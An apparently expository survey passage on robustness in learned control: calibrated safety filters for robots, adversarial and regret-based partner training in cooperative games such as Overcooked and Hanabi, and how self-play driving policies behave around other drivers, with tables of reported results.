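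In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) tested how much the size of the bound matters. Their robots use a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the result of each action. A simulated opponent replaces the ordinary prediction with the worst one that is still plausible. Conformal prediction limits how far this worst prediction may differ from the ordinary one, and another check excludes outcomes unlike anything in the training data.

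In one test, a simulated car had to avoid an obstacle while disturbances shifted its position. Seo and Bajcsy could calculate exactly which states were safe, and they compared the filter's classifications with those results.

| Limit on the opponent | Unsafe states accepted | Safe states rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Half the calibrated limit | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Calibrated limit | 6.6% | 2.3% |
| Twice the calibrated limit | 0.7% | 73.3% |

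They also built a filter for a robot arm that slid fried eggs from a spatula onto a plate. They changed the spatula's surface with tape to imitate differences in oil and friction. The filter reduced failures from 44% to 13%. This is good evidence that a calibrated bound can handle natural variation, but the tape didn't adapt to the robot, as an adversary could. Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge that the guarantee is an average over the conditions used for calibration and may weaken outside them.

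An opponent may not need to create new conditions, because a low average error rate can hide a weakness in existing ones. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) tested filters on a ball moving through a simulated maze with a randomly placed block. They calibrated each filter to accept about 2% of dangerous actions. One filter relied on the world model's internal summary of the camera images, and that summary left out the block. The filter accepted only 1.8% of dangerous actions overall, but 15% of those that were dangerous because of the block. An opponent who could move the block would concentrate on creating dangers of that kind.

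In *Not an Accident*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) also compared random and deliberate testing on humanoid robots, and found failures in all seven safety filters they tested. In scenarios already known to be vulnerable, about 35% of random trials caused a failure, compared with 66% when a program searched for failures.

Updating the bound during use helps only partly. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) uses the filter's prediction errors to adjust when the filter takes over. Such adaptive methods control the long-run error rate, but a patient adversary can succeed even when errors are rare. If the filter relaxes after a long calm period, the adversary can attack then and may need to cause only one collision.

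A bound learned in calm conditions is therefore unreliable once someone benefits from breaking it, unless it reflects a physical limit or something else the adversary can't change. The designer could use physical limits everywhere, but the doubled limit in the table shows how large a drawback that can be.

### When caution stops the robot

*Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) shows that larger assumed errors shrink the set of states that a filter can certify as safe. If the set becomes too small, the filter may reject every action that would make progress.

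Mootz and colleagues measured this in their maze, where the ball braked when a filter rejected an action. They compared three filters. The first used the world model's summary, the second used a summary trained partly on safety, and the third had its own image-processing network, trained only on safety. The last two columns cover the 109 episodes in which the ball could reach the goal.

| Filter | Safe actions refused | Stopped before the goal | Reached the goal |
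|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 72% |
| World model's summary | 30% | 61% | 39% |
| Summary trained partly on safety | 32% | 68% | 32% |
| Separate safety network | 16% | 22% | 72% |

The filter with the separate network cut collisions with the walls from 37% to 6% of episodes and collisions with the block from 11% to 1%, without reducing the number of goals reached. Much of the other filters' caution came from poor information. A filter that can't detect whether a block is ahead has to treat both possibilities alike, so it rejects many safe actions, and stricter calibration makes it reject more. When Mootz and colleagues allowed filters to accept only 0.2% of dangerous actions, the one with the separate network rejected 28% of safe actions, and the one that used the world model's summary rejected 67%.

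Worst-case planning doesn't have to stop a robot, but it easily can if the worst case is physically impossible. In another of Seo and Bajcsy's experiments, a simulated arm had to tilt one block so that a second slid onto a third. One task policy succeeded in 44% of attempts without a filter and in 73% with the calibrated filter. When they removed the check for implausible outcomes, the filter could end up guarding against disasters that would never happen, and the arm never completed the task. The extra caution didn't make the arm safe either, since it still failed in 43% of attempts.

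A robot may also get stuck when its task policy keeps proposing an action that its safety filter blocks. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes robot arms that jittered in front of an obstacle because their task policy followed a fixed plan, and calls this an inherent limitation of such filters. A planner that can find another route might avoid the problem.

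Stopping can also be unsafe. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) gives the examples of a robot that brakes abruptly and spills a hot drink, and one that loses its balance when it freezes. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026), robots that retreated after a safety filter intervened completed substantially more tasks than robots that held still. Filters that changed the planned action as little as possible left considerably more danger, because they could keep the battery close to the hazard.

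A thief could exploit a predictable retreat as well as a predictable stop, by herding the robot into an alley.

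## Adversarial training among agents that need to cooperate

A robot can learn to keep its balance by training against a simulated opponent because it doesn't need the opponent's help. Many other tasks require cooperation, such as when two robots have to settle who goes through a door first, or when a kitchen robot has to work around a human cook. If an opponent takes the partner's place in such a task, it can make success impossible, just as the minimax maze designer could by walling off the goal. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to create training partners that are difficult but not hostile.

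### Why self-play hides weaknesses

A chess program that learns by self-play and leaves its king exposed will soon lose to a copy that attacks the king. The copy gains by finding the weakness, which gives the program a reason to fix it. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah et al., 2025) points out that this incentive reverses when the players share a reward. If a robot cook can't cope with a partner who approaches from the left, both lose reward whenever that happens. The partner therefore learns to approach from the right, and the weakness remains but no longer shows up in training.

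Much of the research uses Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and a score. They carry ingredients to a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it. The standard kitchens differ in how much the cooks need each other. In Forced Coordination, one cook has to pass onions to the other, while in Asymmetric Advantages each can work alone.

Another common test is Hanabi, a card game in which the players work together to lay out coloured, numbered cards in order. They hold their cards facing outward, so each player sees everyone's hand except their own, and they can give only a limited number of hints. Two programs that always play together can develop a private code where a hint about red might mean "play your newest card". A new partner who takes the hint literally will play the wrong card.

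Cross-play, which pairs agents with partners they didn't train with, can reveal such habits. Lauffer and colleagues used self-play to train a policy for Cramped Room, a kitchen layout in the game Overcooked. It scored 240 with a copy of itself, and the two cooks always moved around each other clockwise. With a competent partner that moved anticlockwise, the score fell to 4.6, because each cook waited for the other to get out of the way. That partner would have done well with another cook who moved anticlockwise.

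A search for bad partners found this one, so 4.6 is close to a worst case. But ordinary test partners can be just as bad. In *PopGen* (2026), self-play agents scored zero in Overcooked with the worst partner from a separate test group. In Forced Coordination, two sets of self-play policies from Lauffer and colleagues couldn't work together at all, although their training differed only in how strongly it encouraged random actions.

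The results in Hanabi were less clear. Lauffer and colleagues used small versions with three or four colours instead of five, and were surprised that self-play policies trained with more randomness cooperated fairly well with each other. They suggest that the smaller games, or the policies' lack of memory, may have left less room for private codes.

### An adversary in the kitchen

An obvious remedy is to replace the partner with an adversary that tries to lower the shared score, but this fails when the adversary can make the task impossible. In Cramped Room, the adversary stands in front of the plate dispenser, and nobody can serve any soup. No cook could score above zero with this partner, so the score doesn't reveal the first cook's weaknesses, and the cook has nothing to learn from it.

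Lauffer and colleagues call this self-sabotage: the training objective leads an agent to act against its own interest in the underlying game. They illustrate it with a small game in which the agent in training, or "victim", picks a row and the adversary picks a column. Lauffer and colleagues give both players the same payoff:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

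An adversary that tries to minimize the victim's score always picks E. The victim then scores −1 whether it picks A, B or a mixture of the two, so it has no reason to prefer one to another.

Lauffer and colleagues' solution is to require the adversary to be rational, in the sense that its policy must be a best response to at least one policy that a partner might have. If O is the adversary's training objective, its policy π has to:

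maximise over π: O(π)

subject to: π is a best response to some possible partner policy π′

C is the best response to A, and D is the best response to B. E is never a best response, so the constraint rules it out. If the victim always picks A, the most damaging choice left is D, which gives a score of 0. The victim can now improve by picking B more often. If it picks A with probability p, it scores p against C and 1 − p against D. Its worst-case score is highest when p is one half, so the victim learns to pick A and B equally often and scores 0.5 on average with any rational partner.

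The constraint makes no difference in a zero-sum game, where an adversary that minimises the victim's reward is already maximising its own. It can also permit aggression when interests partly conflict. Lauffer and colleagues tested it in the game of chicken, where each player can push ahead or yield. If both push, each loses 10. If only one pushes, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. Pushing is a best response to a partner who yields, so the constrained adversary always pushed, as the unconstrained one did, and the victim learned to yield. An agent trained this way might keep yielding to partners who would have let it go first.

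### Partners that only pretend to differ

Adversarial diversity uses a similar idea to produce a varied group of training partners. It trains several agents to score well when paired with copies of themselves and badly when paired with each other, in the hope that they will find different ways to do the task.

The agents may instead learn to tell when they have an unfamiliar partner and then sabotage the game. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe this as a handshake in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*. The agent makes an opening move, cooperates if its partner gives the expected reply, and otherwise ruins the game. An earlier method, CoMeDi, tries to prevent this by starting some training games from positions reached with familiar partners and others from positions reached with unfamiliar ones. This makes it harder for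 the agent to tell which kind of partner it has.

Lauffer and colleagues show that confusing the agent isn't enough, using another game with shared payoffs:

| | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose one team plays A and F, and another plays B and H. Each team scores 1, and both mixed pairs score 0. If the first team changes F to G, its own score falls to 0.9, and the mixed pair of B and G scores −1. Adversarial diversity rewards this change if it weights cross-play losses more than a tenth as heavily as self-play gains. G is worse than F whatever the partner does, so the change lowers the score with the other team's player without giving the first team a new way to cooperate. Hiding the partner's identity can't help because the players observe nothing before choosing, but the rationality constraint does help because G is never a best response.

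The same problem appeared in Cramped Room. Agents trained by adversarial diversity scored 240 with themselves and 1.25 with each other, and CoMeDi agents scored 220 and 2. The cross-play scores were low because the agents were blocking the plate dispenser, not because they used different cooking methods. With the rationality constraint, self-play and cross-play scores were both 240.

Lauffer and colleagues' conclusion that Cramped Room allows very little real diversity seems too strong, since their anticlockwise cook was rational and reduced a self-play policy's score to 4.6. It may instead be that cooks who get some practice with each other can learn to pass on either side, while a cook who has only played with a copy of itself can't.

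*Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) measured sabotage more directly, in a simple simulated arena where an agent could end the game by leaving. Its method, which uses a learned simulator to generate extra training games, produced agents that left games with unfamiliar partners less often than CoMeDi's agents did.

### Rational Policy Gradient

Checking whether a policy is a best response to any possible partner would be impractical in a game as large as Overcooked. Lauffer and colleagues' algorithm, Rational Policy Gradient (RPG), avoids the check by giving the adversary a private training partner called a manipulator. The adversary learns only to score well, mainly with its manipulator. The manipulator's role is to behave so that what the adversary learns will cause trouble for the victim.

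Each round of training has these steps:

1. Copy the adversary.
2. Have the copy play with the manipulator, and update it to increase its own reward. Repeat this a set number of times.
3. Have the updated copy play with the victim, and record the victim's score.
4. Adjust the manipulator so that the same lessons would have produced a copy that lowered the victim's score further.
5. Give the real adversary one ordinary update towards a higher reward with its manipulator.

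The victim meanwhile trains to increase its own reward with the adversary. When training ends, the researchers discard the manipulator.

Step 4 is the unusual one. Let θ stand for the adversary's adjustable numbers and m for the manipulator's. If U is the adversary's reward with the manipulator and α is the size of a learning step, one lesson changes θ to:

θ′ = θ + α × (the gradient of U(θ, m) with respect to θ)

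A gradient gives the direction in which a small change increases a quantity fastest. Because θ′ depends on m, the algorithm can calculate how a small change to the manipulator would affect what the victim learns and, as a result, how the victim scores afterwards. This technique is called opponent shaping.

In the first matrix game, if the victim usually picks A, the manipulator learns to pick B. The adversary then finds that D earns the most with its manipulator, and D also exposes the victim's habit. No choice by the manipulator would make E worth picking, so the adversary never learns to pick it.

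The manipulator could cheat by training the adversary only in situations that never arise with the victim, leaving the adversary helpless when it meets the victim. Giving the adversary a little practice with the victim itself prevents this, but too much practice removes the manipulator's influence over the adversary.

Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that the method always produces rational policies. Training is also slow. In their experiments, adversarial diversity about doubled training time, and adding RPG roughly tripled it again.

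### Results in the coin game

Lauffer and colleagues tested the algorithm on a game in which two agents move around a grid collecting red and green coins. When they meet, the game draws one coin from each agent's collection, and both earn a point if the colours match. In this version, neither agent can see where the other is.

They trained victims in seven ways, then attacked each one with new, rational adversaries. One kind of attacker tried to minimise the victim's score. The other tried to maximise regret by finding a way of playing that worked well for another agent but badly for the victim. PAIRED in the table is the regret method used earlier to design mazes, here used to choose a partner.

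| Training | Score in training | Score-minimising attack | Regret-maximising attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Adversarial training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training with RPG | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| PAIRED | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| PAIRED with RPG | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Adversarial diversity | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial diversity with RPG | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.25 |

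Plain adversarial training failed completely because the adversary stopped collecting coins. With the rationality constraint, the victim learned to play and performed well against both new attackers. The constrained version of PAIRED performed even better.

The diversity method did much worse, scoring 0.25 under the regret-maximising attack, hardly better than self-play's 0.16. The other attack didn't expose the weakness in either method, so a score of 0.96 against one rational adversary is poor evidence of robustness. The diversity method may have scored badly partly because the agents couldn't see each other. When they could, agents trained by the diversity method with RPG would start by collecting different colours, then notice the mismatch and switch to matching coins. Agents that rely on watching unfamiliar partners can't adapt this way when they can't see them.

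The diversity method did better in Overcooked. In Forced Coordination, its agents performed nearly perfectly with any partner, including partners trained by other methods. In the harder Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit kitchens, its agents from separate training runs scored much higher with each other than separately trained self-play agents did.

### Choosing partners by regret

Other researchers have tried to generate difficult partners without manipulators. Several of their methods use regret, here the gap between the score that a partner could achieve with its ideal teammate and its score with the agent in training. Some invented scores show what this measure excludes:

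| Partner | With its ideal teammate | With the agent | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always blocks the plates | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moves anticlockwise | 240 | 40 | 200 |
| Blocks the plates unless it gets a handshake | 240 | 0 | 240 |

Some adversarial training methods generate partners that maximise the learner's regret, which is the difference between the best score possible with a partner and the score the learner actually gets. In a cooking game, a partner who always blocks the plates causes no regret, because no teammate could score with that partner. The generator does best by choosing a partner who cooperates only after receiving an arbitrary secret signal, since a teammate who knew the signal would score well and the learner, who doesn't know it, scores badly.

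*ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by measuring regret from positions throughout the game and rewarding the generated partner if it can still succeed with somebody from those positions. The handshake cook loses that reward once it starts blocking, because nobody can then do well with it. The paper compares this approach with Lauffer and colleagues' constraint, which requires a policy to be optimal for some partner from the start of the game. Such a policy could still sabotage the game in positions that its ideal partner would never reach.

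Wang and colleagues tested the idea in a five-step game in which either player could pick a sabotage action that lost the team a point and ended the game. When regret was measured only from the start of the game, the generated partner was almost certain to pick sabotage in over a third of possible positions, whereas with their method the probability was close to zero in every position.

Agents trained with ROTATE had the highest average score with unfamiliar partners in five of six tasks. The most helpful partners weren't always the best to train with. In Counter Circuit, agents did best with unfamiliar partners when the reward for competence was moderate, but in a food-gathering task a larger reward was better.

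Chaudhary and colleagues restrict the available partners instead. They train a model to imitate many cooperative players, then freeze it. An adversary searches the model for the imitation with the highest regret, but it can't add new behaviour, so it shouldn't find sabotage as long as the original players never sabotaged. The adversary's objective still matters, because when it minimised the score instead of maximising regret, it chose imitations that did badly with everyone, including a cook who stood still in a corner.

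They also tested their agents with 40 people, each of whom played six rounds of Overcooked with different agents. In a kitchen with two possible recipes, the new method scored 38% higher than the previous best. In the simpler Counter Circuit, the two methods' scores did not differ significantly, perhaps because both were close to the highest possible score.

An adversary may not even be necessary. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork*, make each training partner by mixing the agent's current policy with random actions, often with a bias towards some of them:

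partner = ε × random policy + (1 − ε) × agent's own policy

The method draws ε at random, tries out many such partners, and trains with those whose scores vary most from game to game. The agent learns little from a partner with whom it always fails or always succeeds. The partner's mistakes are more like a natural hazard than an attack, because they aren't aimed at the agent.

Over the five standard Overcooked kitchens, these agents averaged 94.4 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 40.4 for self-play and 76.8 for an earlier method that kept ε fixed. Without the step that selects difficult partners, the average was still 90.0, so most of the benefit came from the variety of partners. In a separate measure, human players in a study found the agents less frustrating than those trained by the other methods.

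Varying the kitchen can help too. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) trained agents with different partners in many computer-generated kitchens. These agents had never seen the five standard kitchens, but they performed better there than agents trained with the other methods, most of which had used those kitchens for training.

### A partner who wants to fail

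All these methods try to remove saboteurs from training, so the agents they train get little or no practice with real ones. In the coin game, every victim that Lauffer and colleagues trained scored 0.0 against an unconstrained adversary. No training could have changed that, because an agent can't match coins with a player that never collects any. In many real tasks, an agent can limit the damage, such as by working alone or asking for help, but it may never learn to do so if it has trained only with rational partners.

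Adding a third row to the first matrix game shows the problem. Suppose the victim can work alone, which scores 0.3 with C or D but only 0.2 with E, because a saboteur can still interfere slightly. E is still never a best response.

| Adversary in training | What the victim learns | Score with a rational partner | Score with a saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational only | Pick A or B at even odds | 0.5 | −1 |
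| Unrestricted | Always work alone | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The first victim trusts every partner and the second trusts none. If fewer than one partner in seven is a saboteur and the victim can't tell which ones are, trusting every partner gives the higher average score.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that real training can produce the second kind of agent. One of the methods they compared with ROTATE trains an agent with partners that try to minimise its score. This method performed best in Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can work alone, but worst in Forced Coordination and the food-gathering task, where agents have to cooperate to score.

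Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, train an agent for the worst mixture of possible partners, rather than for the single worst partner or a mixture fixed in advance. The agent was more robust than self-play agents in cooking tasks. But the agent can prepare only for the partners the designer includes, and designers in this field rarely include an enemy. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) notes that research on teamwork with unfamiliar partners considers only agents whose goals never conflict. Wang and colleagues likewise assume that the partners in their tests act in good faith.

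An agent that could recognise a saboteur wouldn't have to treat every partner alike, but a partner's behaviour may not reveal its motive. Wang and colleagues imagine a robot chef in a narrow kitchen that stops for the rest of the session if anyone comes too close. It might have learned this from a rule meant to protect people, or from an objective that rewarded it for making its partner fail. The other cook sees the same blocked kitchen in both cases. If the robot is only being cautious, the cook can solve the problem by keeping a greater distance in the next session, but a saboteur would find another way to block the kitchen.

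## What driving policies trained by self-play expect of other drivers

On one trip, a car can meet wet roads and other natural hazards, selfish drivers whose interests partly match its own, and occasionally an adversary, such as a fraudster staging a collision.

A driving policy trained by self-play practices in a simulated city where copies of it control the other vehicles, so it learns to depend on how those copies drive. For example, it may pull out into a gap that will be large enough only if the oncoming car slows down. In that sense it "expects" the other car to slow down, but a human driver may not.

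### One policy with many driving styles

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple trained driving policies in a simulator called Gigaflow (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). Up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians share each simulated world, and one neural network controls them all. A full training run simulates 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years, of driving in less than ten days.

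If every copy had the same aims, the policy would meet only one kind of driver. Gigaflow therefore gives each road user a different reward, which in simplified form is:

reward = w₁ × goals reached − w₂ × collisions − w₃ × red lights run + terms for lane position and comfort

The simulator draws the weights at random, so some drivers are cautious, others are likely to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. The policy receives its own weights as input but not anyone else's, so it has to respond to an approaching car with no input that specifies whether that car is careful or reckless.

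None of these drivers is an adversary. A reckless driver loses little by crashing, but it gains nothing from making someone else crash.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy on three driving benchmarks without further training, and it beat the previous best result on each. CARLA uses hand-designed dangers, such as a pedestrian who darts into the road. The other two, nuPlan and Waymax, start from recordings of real traffic. In these tests, the other cars followed versions of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a set of rules for keeping a safe distance from the car in front.

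The policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios and 187 in 44,097 Waymax scenarios. The researchers reviewed them all and judged only five, all in Waymax, to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. More than half of the Waymax collisions came from unavoidable behaviour by other cars, such as swerving straight into the policy's car. An attacker could do the same thing on purpose, so a collision that doesn't count against the policy may still reveal a weakness.

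The policy does respond to what other drivers do. It changed lanes when a scripted car cut in, and it briefly entered the oncoming lane to get away when a tailgater accelerated. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a similar response in a camera-based planner that learned from a Gigaflow policy. The planner slowed down for a braking car, then passed it once the car had stopped.

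Gigaflow's most striking result, an average of 17.5 years of driving between incidents, comes from a test in which every road user ran the same policy, with weights set to prioritise safety. The result shows how well the policy drives among cautious copies of itself, but not how it would perform among other drivers.

### Familiar and unfamiliar traffic

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, tested policies trained by self-play without random reward weights. The policies caused almost no collisions when driving among copies of themselves, but their collision rate was about ten times as high among cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Training for up to 100 billion steps did not reliably reduce the collision rate among IDM cars. This result is similar to that of the cooks who could work only with copies of themselves.

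The table shows one policy's scores out of 100 in different kinds of traffic. A run scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or doesn't reach its goal. Otherwise, the score depends on comfort and lane-keeping.

| Other cars | Scenes with many interactions | Random scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained the same way | 59.5 | 64.6 |
| Aggressive drivers | 46.5 | 58.0 |
| IDM | 45.1 | 58.1 |
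| Normal drivers | 42.6 | 55.3 |
| Cautious drivers | 40.1 | 52.3 |
| Recordings of people | 37.1 | 53.4 |

Cautious traffic was harder for the policy than aggressive traffic, perhaps partly because cautious cars drive slowly and block the road. If self-play had simply taught the policy to trust other drivers, aggressive traffic should have been harder. The policy seems to depend more on other drivers behaving in familiar ways than on their being considerate.

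A little human data can make a policy's driving more compatible with people's. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained a model to imitate 30 minutes of human driving. They then trained a policy by self-play, with a penalty for departing from that model's choices. In tests where the other cars replayed recorded human driving, the policy caused collisions in 0.7% of runs, compared with 2.1% for ordinary self-play. But it left the road more often, in 1.4% of runs compared with 0.6%.

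In one example, the ordinary policy drove through narrow gaps while the one trained with human data waited for other cars to pass. The recorded drivers couldn't brake for a car that cut in front of them, though drivers on a real road might. These tests therefore penalise a policy for relying on other drivers to yield, even where people would have done so.

The choice of test traffic can also hide a benefit of self-play. The carmaker Xiaomi uses self-play to train the version of its driving policy intended for real roads, because rule-based and replayed cars don't respond as people do. Its technical report, *DriveZero* (2026), found little benefit on the nuPlan benchmark and attributes this to the benchmark's use of IDM, a rule-based driver model, for the other cars.

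### When both cars brake

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) of the University of Tartu in Estonia tried to reproduce Gigaflow's approach. They trained networks about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's on a map of Tartu, where they hope to use the policy in a real car.

The training also used random reward weights. A car that collides at v metres per second loses C × (1 + 0.1v), where the weight C is between 0 and 1. It gains 0.25 for reaching a waypoint. In a collision at 10 m/s, a car with a C of 1 loses as much as it would gain from eight waypoints. At the same speed, a car with a C of 0.05 loses only 0.1, so it can come out ahead if the collision gets it to one more waypoint.

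On CARLA's standard test routes, the researchers' better policy had a driving score of 29 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. The policy lost many points for running red lights and stop signs, so the difference is weak evidence of how it treats other drivers. Most of the red-light violations the researchers inspected came from a mismatch between the rules in training and in the test. The policy collided with other vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow did.

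The policy got stuck in 17% of the CARLA scenarios. In some of these, it pulled out to pass a car while another was coming the other way. Both cars braked in time, but then neither did anything to resolve the stand-off. In others, the policy stopped in the middle of a tight turn even though it had room to finish, probably because it had not trained on such turns. The policy therefore failed to negotiate with another driver in fewer than 17% of the scenarios.

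Sisask and colleagues say one of the policy's failures is that it relies too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation. Their junction tests help explain why this could be a problem. In each of 63 encounters, a car on a main road met one on a side road with a give-way line, and the two would have collided if both had kept their speed. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters. Hiding the line from the policy changed which car gave way in only one encounter.

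In self-play, copies of the Tartu policy learned a way to settle who goes first that differs from the traffic code. A person driving on the main road would expect a car on the side road to wait, but a car running the Tartu policy might pull out and rely on the person to brake. In the CARLA simulator, the policy had two collisions because it failed to give way at four-way stops.

Pedestrians in the Tartu simulator followed fixed paths whatever the cars did, so by the definitions used here they were natural hazards. The policy seems to have learned to treat them as such. When a pedestrian was walking over a crossing, the policy usually drove behind them instead of stopping, and in 15% of cases it drove across in front of them. When a pedestrian was waiting at the kerb, the policy stopped only 39% of the time. A real pedestrian may step back or freeze when a car approaches, so passing behind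 them is risky.

The Tartu experiment also shows that a careful driver can do little to avoid a reckless one, even if its policy has learned that some drivers are reckless. Near the end of training, cars with a C below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of pairs would include such a car. If one car in a pair had a low C, the other's C made little difference to the risk.

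### Rewarding cars for confusing their neighbours

Developers can train some cars to look for the policy's weaknesses instead of relying on random recklessness. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave half the cars in each training run, the "probing" cars, a bonus for confusing their neighbours. The other half, the "neutral" cars, received only the ordinary driving reward.

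To measure uncertainty, U, the method runs a car's network five times, with different parts switched off at random each time. U is high when the runs produce different actions or different predictions of how well the trip will go. It is a good guide to difficulty, since in tests of the finished policy, the tenth of cars with the highest U failed about 15 times as often as the tenth with the lowest.

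A probing car's bonus at time t is:

(1/3) × Σ [Uⱼ(t) − Uⱼ(t − 1)], summed over the three nearest cars j

If the neighbours' uncertainty rises by 0.3, 0.15 and 0, the probing car's bonus is 0.15. If their uncertainty is unchanged at the next step, the bonus is zero, so the car gains nothing by staying near cars that are already confused. It also earns the ordinary driving reward, which makes it less hostile than an adversary rewarded only when its neighbours fail.

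Marvi and colleagues tested the finished policy in its neutral role. In the Waymo tests, it controlled every car. In the nuPlan and Argoverse 2 tests, which used data it had not trained on, it controlled one car while the others repeated their recorded movements.

| Test | Score, ordinary self-play | Score, with probing cars | Collisions, ordinary self-play | Collisions, with probing cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
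| Waymo | 99.29% | 99.41% | 1.92% | 2.25% |
| nuPlan | 97.97% | 99.12% | 9.61% | 9.53% |
| Argoverse 2 | 78.03% | 82.39% | 9.66% | 9.84% |

The score is supposed to be the share of runs in which a car reaches its goal without a collision. By that definition, a score of 99.12% means that collisions occurred in at most 0.88% of runs, but the reported rate is 9.53%. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so the scores are weak evidence about safety. In the transfer tests, collision rates hardly changed, but more cars reached their goals (93.1% compared with 89.3% on Argoverse 2).

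The replayed cars follow their recorded paths whatever the policy does, so they neither cooperate nor attack, and are closer to natural hazards than to drivers. A policy that relies on others to give way may collide with them, so they are a reasonable test of whether a policy trusts other drivers too much. They can't test whether the policy could handle a driver who wanted it to crash, or whether probing had made it too wary of drivers who would have let it in.

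The higher collision rate on Waymo data might mean that some of the probing cars' boldness carried over into neutral driving. Marvi and colleagues attribute the extra collisions to failed attempts to reach the goal and argue that the score matters more, because an overly cautious car can avoid collisions by never finishing its trip. Another of their experiments gives slight support for carry-over. When the network had no input indicating its role, its Waymo score fell to 99.18%, just below ordinary self-play. The result varied too much between training runs to be conclusive, but it suggests that a policy needs its role as an input to keep the two driving styles separate.

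Marvi and colleagues also tried a small-scale version of Gigaflow's random weights. It scored 94.70% on Waymo data and 91.82% on nuPlan, well below ordinary self-play. It varied only three weights and trained for 1.5 billion steps, whereas Gigaflow trains for over a trillion. A policy may need much more training to benefit from meeting many kinds of driver.

### Choosing when to push ahead

Self-play policies can also be too cautious. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started with a policy that had trained for 100 billion steps with random reward weights. In Distelzweig and colleagues' interactive scenes, that policy ran out of time in 23.1% of runs and caused a collision in 3.8%. In many of the timeouts, it kept giving way or stayed in a deadlock.

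Because the policy takes its reward weights as an input, developers can make it more aggressive without retraining it. This raised its score from 58.5 to 69.9, but the rate of collisions it caused rose from 3.75% to 4.38%. Wei and colleagues wanted it to push ahead only where that would help. Their method, CounterPlay, works as follows:

1. Find a run that failed, and go back to an earlier point where the policy's own estimate of its prospects was still fairly high.
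2. Retry from there in five driving styles, from cautious to aggressive.
3. Keep a retry only if the car reaches its goal and no other vehicle crashes or leaves the road that would not have done so, or does so sooner.
4. Repeat the best retry with new random draws to check that it wasn't luck.
5. Train the policy, in its normal style, to imitate the successful retry.

| Policy | Style in the test | Score | Runs with a collision it caused |
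|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Normal | 58.5 | 3.75% |
| Original | Aggressive | 69.9 | 4.38% |
| More self-play | Normal | 58.7 | 2.17% |
| Trained to imitate aggressive driving everywhere | Normal | 65.4 | 4.46% |
| CounterPlay | Normal | 66.6 | 2.57% |
| CounterPlay | Between normal and aggressive | 73.6 | 1.79% |

CounterPlay turned 45.9% of the original policy's timeouts into successful trips, compared with 4.9% for the same amount of extra self-play. In the normal style, it caused slightly more collisions than extra self-play did, so there may have been a small tradeoff between completing trips and avoiding collisions.

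Most of the improvement came from aggressive retries. With only those, the score was 65.8, close to the full method's 66.6, but the policy caused collisions in 3.06% of runs. With only cautious retries, the score was 57.0, lower than before the extra training. Letting the method choose among retry styles therefore improved safety more than progress.

Wei and colleagues checked for harm to other vehicles when they selected retries, but they did not measure how the finished policy affects other vehicles. A bolder car might reach its goal by making others brake hard or swerve.

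### Drivers who learn that a car will give way

The cars in these benchmarks follow fixed rules, fixed policies or recordings. They may react to a car during an encounter, but unlike human drivers, they can't learn from one encounter how to take advantage of the next.

Suppose a driver can save 5 seconds by pushing in front of a robotaxi that gives way. If it doesn't give way, both have to brake hard, which costs the driver the equivalent of 20 seconds. If p is the probability that the robotaxi gives way, pushing in is worthwhile when:

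5p > 20(1 − p)

Pushing in front of a robotaxi saves a driver time on average when p, the probability that the robotaxi gives way, is above 0.8. If robotaxis give way 95% of the time, the driver gains an average of 3.75 seconds per encounter. At 75%, the driver loses an average of 1.25 seconds. A company that makes its cars slightly more cautious could raise p above 0.8 and find that many more people push in. A test with recorded traffic would miss this effect, because the recorded drivers behave the same way whatever p is.

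Fleets of autonomous cars may be easier to exploit than human drivers. Someone who pushes in front of human drivers can't be sure how the next one will react, but if every car in a fleet runs the same policy, what works on one should work on the rest.

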